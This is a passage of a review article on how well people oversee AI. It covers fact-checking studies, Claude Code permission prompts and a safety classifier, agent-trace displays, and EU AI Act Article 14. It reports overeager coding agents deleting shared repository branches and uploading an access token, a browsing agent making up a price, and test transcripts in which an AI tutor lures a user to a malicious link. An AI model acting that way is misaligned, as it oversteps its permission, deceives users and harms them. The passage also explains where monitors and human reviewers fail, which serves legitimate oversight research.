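| Last | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Last | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Within the last round, evidence added 0.2 points, or about four sentences, which could easily be chance. Practised raters without help were already a point above the first round. They also had fewer ratings per sentence to combine, 3.6 on average, so more ratings might have brought them closer to 91.3%. The ten-group experiment is still the best evidence that quotations help, because its groups worked at the same time and did not overlap. Quotations improved individual accuracy on its 280 sentences by six points, which would add only about 0.9 points to the total.

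Over the same period, unassisted raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, a slightly larger gain than evidence had produced. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice on the study's task and on other teams' fact-checking work. Weaker raters may also have dropped out, which would raise the average even if no one improved. The baseline is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the accuracy of the first round's majority vote on the whole set as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

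The AI's verdicts could still mislead raters after practice. In the last round, those who saw the full fact-check with confidence scored 70.0% on the 280 sentences, compared with 74.1% for those without help (p = .004). In the ten-group experiment, the same kind of help had made no significant difference overall, because its benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. Better raters had less to gain from the AI's correct verdicts, but its mistakes could still lower their scores. Jain and colleagues conclude that a form of help can stop working as its users improve. This finding appears to be new, at least for AI raters, since most earlier experiments tested people in a single session.

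A company that tests an assistant on new raters and then uses it for a year could therefore end up with worse ratings than if it had removed the assistant. It would notice only if it kept an unassisted group for comparison. Jain and colleagues call complementary performance "a moving target" and advise designers to keep adjusting the help and the threshold. They also expect this testing to become harder as AI improves, because experts will find it more difficult to supply the correct answers it requires.

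### Beyond fact-checking

Jain later directed a second study, published in May 2026, to test whether the approach works on other tasks. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including web searches, long stories, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Three of the sources were transcripts of an AI assistant, and people had to say whether it was behaving suspiciously. In some, an AI tutor tried to get a student to click on a dubious link. The AI rater was GPT-5-mini. The human raters were 420 online workers with experience of evaluating AI, who could use the web and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

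The researchers set their thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier threshold. They left out one set of simple factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. On the remaining 952 test questions, majority votes of unassisted people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. The best way of dividing the work reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, which could easily be chance. The researchers planned the study to detect a gain as large as the one in 2025, and the study was far too small to confirm a gain of this size.

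People could have contributed much more. They were right on 85 questions that the AI got wrong, and a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 77.8%. But the AI was confident on most of these questions, so the confidence-based rule sent only nine of them to people. On the transcripts of suspicious behaviour, the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. People and the AI often noticed different things in these transcripts. In the tutoring ones, people caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, and the AI caught technical threats such as disguised links. These disagreements may be the most useful in the study for detecting deception by an AI, but they could not be identified from the AI's confidence.

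The second study also tried two kinds of help on 122 test questions that the AI was unsure about. One group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. For another group of 59, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and asked people to answer the rest. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The scores for individual responses were:

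| Help | All 122 questions | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Delegated subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The AI alone scored 37.7%. People who saw its top two answers scored slightly higher, but mainly by adopting its correct answers. Where the AI was wrong, their gain of about five points was not significant. On the story questions, their accuracy rose from 35% to 54%, apparently because the suggestions helped them know what to look for in a long text. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

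The researchers describe the uneven gain as over-reliance. It would not meet the 2025 definition, because people with the suggestions did no worse than unassisted people on questions the AI got wrong. But they still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time on those questions, which is a concern.

The results of delegating subtasks varied widely by type of task, though each type had few questions. By majority vote, accuracy on web-search questions rose from 45% to 55%, because people could look up each missing fact separately. On graduate-level science it fell from 50% to 8%, and on the 17 transcripts of suspicious behaviour it was zero. The model had split those conversations by topic and left out the question people were supposed to judge. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten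 subtasks about matters such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and people who only answer an AI's subtasks can't notice that kind of omission.

In both studies, people benefited from an AI's conclusions mainly when those conclusions were right. How much people added to the AI's work varied, largely because the tasks were different. In 2025, people outperformed the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. In 2026, a majority vote of unassisted people was right on 35.2% of the uncertain questions, slightly less than the AI. On web-search questions, the closest match to fact-checking, dividing the work raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This is the same 1.6-point gain as in 2025, but it amounts to only three questions. The second study did not test evidence without conclusions, so DeepMind's most promising result still has no direct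 replication.

People disagree about how long humans will have something to add. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in a post also called *Human-AI Complementarity*, argued that people must stay involved because they are the source of information about human values. One reader replied that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, which would make the committee unnecessary. Bridgers answered that people would still have to check whether those predictions were accurate. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that people would be able to judge their accuracy.

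Members of the team have since left Google DeepMind to pursue this work full time. *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment* announces a nonprofit with $11 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $4 million is still only pledged. The nonprofit plans to spend its first six months building better judges by combining people and AI. According to the announcement, most research on scalable oversight uses language models instead of human judges, partly because they are cheaper and faster.

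## Supervising coding agents: permission prompts and finished work

DeepMind's raters judged one sentence at a time and had no other task. A developer supervising a coding agent has to decide whether to let it act, usually in the middle of other work, and later whether the result is any good.

A coding agent works in a loop. The developer describes a task, and the model responds with a request to read a file, edit one or run a command. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which makes its next request. A session can take hundreds of steps. Before a step that might do damage, the program can pause, show the developer the command, and wait for them to approve or reject it.

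Reviewing the code afterwards would not be enough, because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Anthropic therefore made approval the default in its agent, Claude Code. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the company writes that asking for approval "keeps users safe" and lists incidents from its internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic describes these agents as overeager because they were trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

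A permission prompt protects people only if they can tell what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a single line of raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

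### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic concludes that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show this, for the same reason that counting acceptances could not distinguish reviewers A and B in the first section. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users who approve 97% reject 30 commands in 1,000, which would be more than enough to stop the dangerous one if it were among those they rejected.

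Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they don't approve everything. Plans are also easier to read than commands. But users may reject a plan to ask for a different one, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they catch mistakes.

Users' choice of settings is better evidence that prompts were failing. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Those sessions would have had no check without an automated one.

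Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. One interviewee explained the pressure to approve by saying that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of being faster.

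In a survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but the result does not support the idea that knowing about the risk is enough to make people check.

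### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic then tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action.

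The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many each caught alone, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore gained 0.6 percentage points.

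If the errors had been independent, testers would have caught the same share of the classifier's 116 misses as of everything else:

0.136 × 116 ≈ 16

They caught six. If we treat each session as a separate trial, a count this low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both people and the classifier. Two checks that fail on the same cases give less protection than you would expect from their separate success rates, and here one of the checks was already weak.

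Testers were also less likely to reject a dangerous command when it came later in a session. They rejected about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already dealt with 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, unless the vendor chose the command's position at random, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did.

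### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, the classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. By its own count, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

The testers were working in an artificial environment, where a deleted database would have had no consequences for them. They would probably have been more careful with their own projects. But they were paid professionals who knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous.

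A planted command is also unlike a typical agent error, which is often a reasonable step taken too far. Anthropic's March post reports a less favorable figure for such errors, with the classifier missing 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

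We can't separate the 1,053 testers' ability to recognise danger from their general willingness to click "reject", because there is no matching figure for how often they rejected harmless commands. Ordinary users reject 3% of prompts, so the testers' 13.6% suggests they recognised some danger, though not much.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how common harm is overall.

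Even with these objections, people clicking through prompts are unlikely to be a strong safeguard. If developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss more than half of them.

### What vigilance research would have predicted

The testers had other work to do, and almost every request they saw was harmless. Research on pilots and baggage screeners predicts that people will be poor at detecting dangerous commands under both conditions, and that their detection will decline over time. Neither of Anthropic's posts cites this research. The March post describes "approval fatigue" as something the company saw in its users.

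By the definitions used here, the original design overlooked the earlier findings, because it relied on people paying attention through a long run of harmless requests. The August experiment found the decline again, with far more participants than the classic studies. The match is not exact, because Anthropic did not include a condition in which dangerous commands were common. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the problem came from their rarity.

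Fatigue can't be the main cause either. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had much reason to be tired. Even if fatigue caused the entire decline, perfect rest breaks would only have raised detection from 5% to about 17%. Testers may have approved commands from the start because they could not read them quickly enough, or because they saw the prompt as an obstacle to the task they were being paid for.

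Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied an easier version of the task. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money or sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually stopped about 60% of this overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They had only 18 requests to review, all described in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. Human-factors research would predict better detection for all these reasons, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much each one mattered.

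Automated review did not perform best in Yan's study, where about 46% of the overreach went ahead when a model reviewed the actions. The reviewing model was not Anthropic's classifier, and the actions were milder than a plainly dangerous command, but the result is still a reason not to assume that automated review generally achieves 89%.

### Deciding in advance

Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules beforehand than by judging prompts that interrupt them. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. This group let through about 60% of the overreach, more than either of the other groups.

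The rules had little effect because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to a prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules permitted only 15. Each person in the group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but seeing fewer did not make them more careful.

Zhong and colleagues propose making mistakes reversible instead. They analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports involved both). People chose to report these cases, so they don't show how often reviews fail.

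The file system YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed in the separate area for the user to review. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS still requires the user's permission before an agent can access sensitive files. Users make one decision about the results of many commands instead of a decision about each command, which is an improvement if people can review results well.

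### Checking work that looks finished

An agent usually leaves a trace of its work, which may include its plan, a list of its actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether such traces help people find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

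In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and made one up. Half of the people affected noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's trace. People did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, recognising only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. They did best with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, recognising 65%. This ranking is uncertain because the tasks differed between the three designs. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable process can still include a badly executed step, which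 a summary of the process tends to hide.

In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to the evidence. They compared this version with the ordinary display on eight tasks, half of which had wrong answers.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
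| Confidence when people caught a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers found no meaningful effect on accuracy. Working back from their averages, people appear to have caught exactly 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The four-point difference came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. With the new display, people therefore found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they were surer of the wrong answers they accepted. The study had only 12 participants, so the estimates for time and confidence are rough, and the time saving could be chance. Green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met in its trace.

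*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined code instead of answers. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

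Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better guide to success, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed.

Most of those who failed had made some effort to check. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

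| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect in other ways. The largest drop was between the number of people who checked something and the number who checked the right thing. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A reminder to verify would do little for someone who believes they are already verifying, which may partly explain why such reminders failed in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

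Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing their results from the first three tasks. Their confidence did not become more accurate. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain. If the drop holds up, it limits how much developers can expect from training users by showing them an agent's failures, which helped somewhat with diagnostic aids in the human-factors studies.

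Dissanayake and colleagues drew on Bainbridge and the complacency research, and designed their experiment to test whether failures bring people's attention back. The hidden defects in the experiment also relate to a shortcut that developers use in practice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

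### Does supervising make people worse at it?

In a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to agents. They argue that people supervise badly and, further, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who still write code are best placed to notice a subtle mistake, but coding agents are meant to write the code for them.

This claim combines a loss of attention within a session and a loss of skill over months, and there is stronger evidence for the first. Anthropic's testers became less attentive within a session, if we accept the comparison between early and late prompts. For loss of skill from using agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on people's accounts of their own decline and on studies of other uses of AI, such as an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. No study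 described here followed the same developers over time and tested their ability to find errors.

Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. Experienced users may have stopped reading individual requests and started watching for signs that the work is going wrong. That could be a sensible use of attention, although the data don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

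Mitchell and colleagues collect their remedies into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's; answer a question before a consequential step |
| Choice of decisions | Let the agent act freely within limits; review related changes together; automate checks that need no judgement |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Track review times; plant known errors |
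| Training | Practise the task without AI; learn what errors to expect |
| Scheduling | Enforce breaks; share long tasks among several people |
| Role design | Separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval |

The studies in this section support some of these measures more than others. Breaks would probably help little with permission prompts, because testers missed so many commands at the start. Tracking review times looks more promising, because time distinguished success from failure in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, while eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably do so. But if a company rewards long reviews, reviewers may leave the window open without reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the risk that managers would use the data to judge employees.

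Separating the roles of user and supervisor addresses a cause that the other remedies don't. A developer who wants a task finished is poorly placed to decide whether to interrupt it. Airlines and hospitals can assign a second person to check, but a developer working alone with an agent fills both roles. Having a second person supervise every session would take up much of the time that the agent saves.

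Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent asks for permission to act, so its supervisor has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The improvement between the two halves of the Python experiment suggests that people can learn some of it quickly when they find out what they missed, though developers at work often never find out.

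### If the classifier handles most prompts

Anthropic's answer is to ask people less often. Claude Code automatically allows harmless actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, and the classifier evaluates the rest using the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. In Anthropic's tests, it performed worse when given both those explanations and the results of earlier actions. DeepMind's human raters had also done better with evidence alone than when they were also shown the AI's reasoning and verdict. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

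Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with this, since their own list includes automated checks and limits within which an agent can act freely. But they do not accept that better tools are enough, and argue that no tool by itself can preserve the skills people need for the decisions still left to them.

One of those decisions is what the user wants, which only the user can settle. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals are poor evidence of what people want, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned its permissions from past approvals could end up allowing actions that people had approved only because they weren't paying attention.

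People may also judge better if they see only the actions that the classifier has stopped. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the classifier has the error rates given in the March post. Out of 100,000 actions, it would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A reviewer would then see 483 requests instead of 100,000, and 17% of them would be dangerous instead of 0.1%. Research on rare targets suggests that people would catch a larger share of the dangerous actions they review when those actions are more common. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead unseen, so someone would still have to sample the allowed actions to learn what the classifier misses.

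In its March post, Anthropic still advises people to carefully review actions that could seriously damage a live system themselves rather than rely on the classifier. It also warns that auto mode might be less safe for someone who really does check every action. The results from the 1,053 testers suggest that such checking is uncommon when prompts are frequent. A developer who sees a prompt once a week might take it more seriously, or might assume that anything the classifier didn't flag is safe, as Skitka's participants did when their aid was silent. Anthropic tested its classifier and its human reviewers separately, so its experiment can't show how people behave when they know the classifier has already checked.

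## Laws that require human oversight

When Anthropic found that people were poor at reviewing permission prompts, it could show them fewer. Companies that sell AI for hiring, lending or border control in the European Union will have less choice, because the AI Act requires them to build such systems so that people can oversee them. The Act includes a specific warning about automation bias.

### What Article 14 requires

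Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already fall under EU safety law. Others serve purposes that the Act lists, in areas such as education, credit scoring, criminal justice and asylum. The article mainly binds the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, rather than the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

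The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text in five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The second sets the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the third, oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

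- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically ("automation bias")
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

The fifth paragraph concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of names. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's effect. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, a second crew member did not reduce errors, but those pairs flew together. Two people who check a match separately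 can't defer to each other, though both may still defer to the computer.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. Providers control the interface and instructions, while deployers control workload, staffing and working conditions, which also affect how carefully people check the system's output. Only the provider's duty mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the deployer's duty as covering it too.

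The Act's oversight rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, says they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for products under safety law. One reason the regulation gives for simplifying the rules is that technical standards for complying with them were late.

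Systems already on the market on those dates stay exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer could buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without Article 14 applying. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The amendment also replaced the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough with a weaker duty to take measures that support such understanding.

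### How automation bias entered the law

The term "automation bias" was already in the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021. Laux and Ruschemeier searched the legislative history for an explanation and found little. The fullest account is in an opinion of the European Parliament, which warned that people may trust an AI more than their own judgement and referred to experiments without naming any. This passage does not appear in the preamble of the final Act. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the record contains no explanation of why it names only this one.

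They suggest that legislators may mind a person's own mistake less than the mistake of wrongly deferring to a machine. That would explain why the Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. But the omission gives providers a reason to design systems that lead overseers to reject too many correct outputs, and part of the harm would fall on the people whose cases are decided wrongly.

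The Act's definition also covers only part of what psychologists mean by automation bias. Relying on "output" better describes following a wrong recommendation than missing a problem the machine never reported. Awareness seems to help more with the first error, the only one of the two that Skitka's training reduced.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Governments relied on human oversight for years before the Act. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on risk-assessment tools. The documents take three approaches to human oversight.

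| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the rule |
| Leave the decision to a person's discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and what they suggest is unlikely to help or very hard to achieve |

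The best-known rule of the first kind is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed the loophole that Green describes. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring company Schufa, it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it. This can be true even if an employee has the power to decide otherwise. The test therefore concerns what people do with the output, and Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Article 14 and still fail it.

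Green draws on Bainbridge, Skitka, and Parasuraman and Manzey, as well as newer studies of algorithms in government, to argue that people cannot do what these policies expect. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode a risk-assessment tool by detaining defendants it had recommended for release. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how one weighs liberty against risk. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

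Green also cites a contrary study, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that people improve on an AI's decisions when they are better at the task than the AI. The evidence therefore shows that nobody should assume oversight works, though not that it always fails.

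Green's second criticism is that requiring oversight can do harm even if nobody relies on it to catch errors. The requirement makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame the employee who approved the output.

Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and supply evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and approved it through a democratic process. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm in its decisions, even with a human overseer.

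This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but an agency would have to repeat its tests after approval, for as long as it used the system. In DeepMind's study, a form of help that had made no overall difference to new raters made experienced ones less accurate.

### Professionals advised by a discriminatory AI

The Commission's own Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

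The applicants they judged came from a group of 528 members of the public who, earlier that year, had added up sets of numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used them and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

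Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the models. Those with the generic model were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, while those with the fair model were told that it would not. The warning had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that overseers followed the AI in 55% of cases, regardless of which model they had.

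A person who ignored the AI and picked at random would have agreed with it 50% of the time, so its influence was weak, but it still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

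Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The low rate of agreement supports the finding of aversion, since most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. But overseers who mostly ignore a system can still absorb some of its bias, and a measure of overall reliance would not reveal this.

The experiment only partly tested mandated oversight, because it paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed, so treating applicants fairly earned them nothing. The generic models were also more accurate in the researchers' own checks (about 91% against 85%), so participants could earn more by following them. Real overseers may face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance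 on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Reasons for review besides catching errors

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. It also makes a named person answerable for a decision, gives the people affected someone to appeal to, and spares them from being judged by a machine alone. Some of this has legal backing. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention in automated decisions to fairness.

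A detection rate is not well defined for some decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that no standard outside the legal process can establish that a judge's ruling was correct, so the ruling can only be reviewed through another legal procedure.

The three purposes depend on the quality of review to different degrees. Accountability depends on it heavily, because an overseer who had no realistic chance of noticing an error can take the blame for it but can't explain or prevent it. This is the shift in responsibility that Green worries about. Dignity requires less accuracy but still requires attention, and an official who approves every recommendation in a few seconds has not considered anyone individually.

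The case for human review is strongest in appeals, where the affected person argues that the decision is wrong and may supply facts that the system lacked. Errors are probably much more common among appealed decisions than among decisions overall, and research on rare targets suggests that people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. But Green points out that people must appeal after the harm has happened, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. A right to appeal can therefore supplement routine checks but can't replace them.

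### What effective oversight would take

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of what a requirement like Article 14 would involve. Its 20 authors, from fields including psychology, law and computer science, developed it from a 2025 seminar. The paper defines oversight as effective if it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. This standard is stricter than Article 14's list of abilities, because a person can have all of those abilities without reducing either.

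Human oversight can be divided into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action they can take in time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers most of these conditions but does not address willingness. Interviews with hiring and banking professionals suggest that unwillingness to intervene is a real obstacle.

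Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a single AI report, developers look for declining performance across many reports, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The second layer matters most for discrimination, because a pattern over hundreds of choices between men and women can show that a recruiter is biased, while a single choice can't.

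The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other, which could also happen with the Act's two-person check. The exercise shows that the template helps designers find gaps in a written design, but no experiment has yet compared oversight designed with the template to oversight designed without it.

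### Testing whether oversight works

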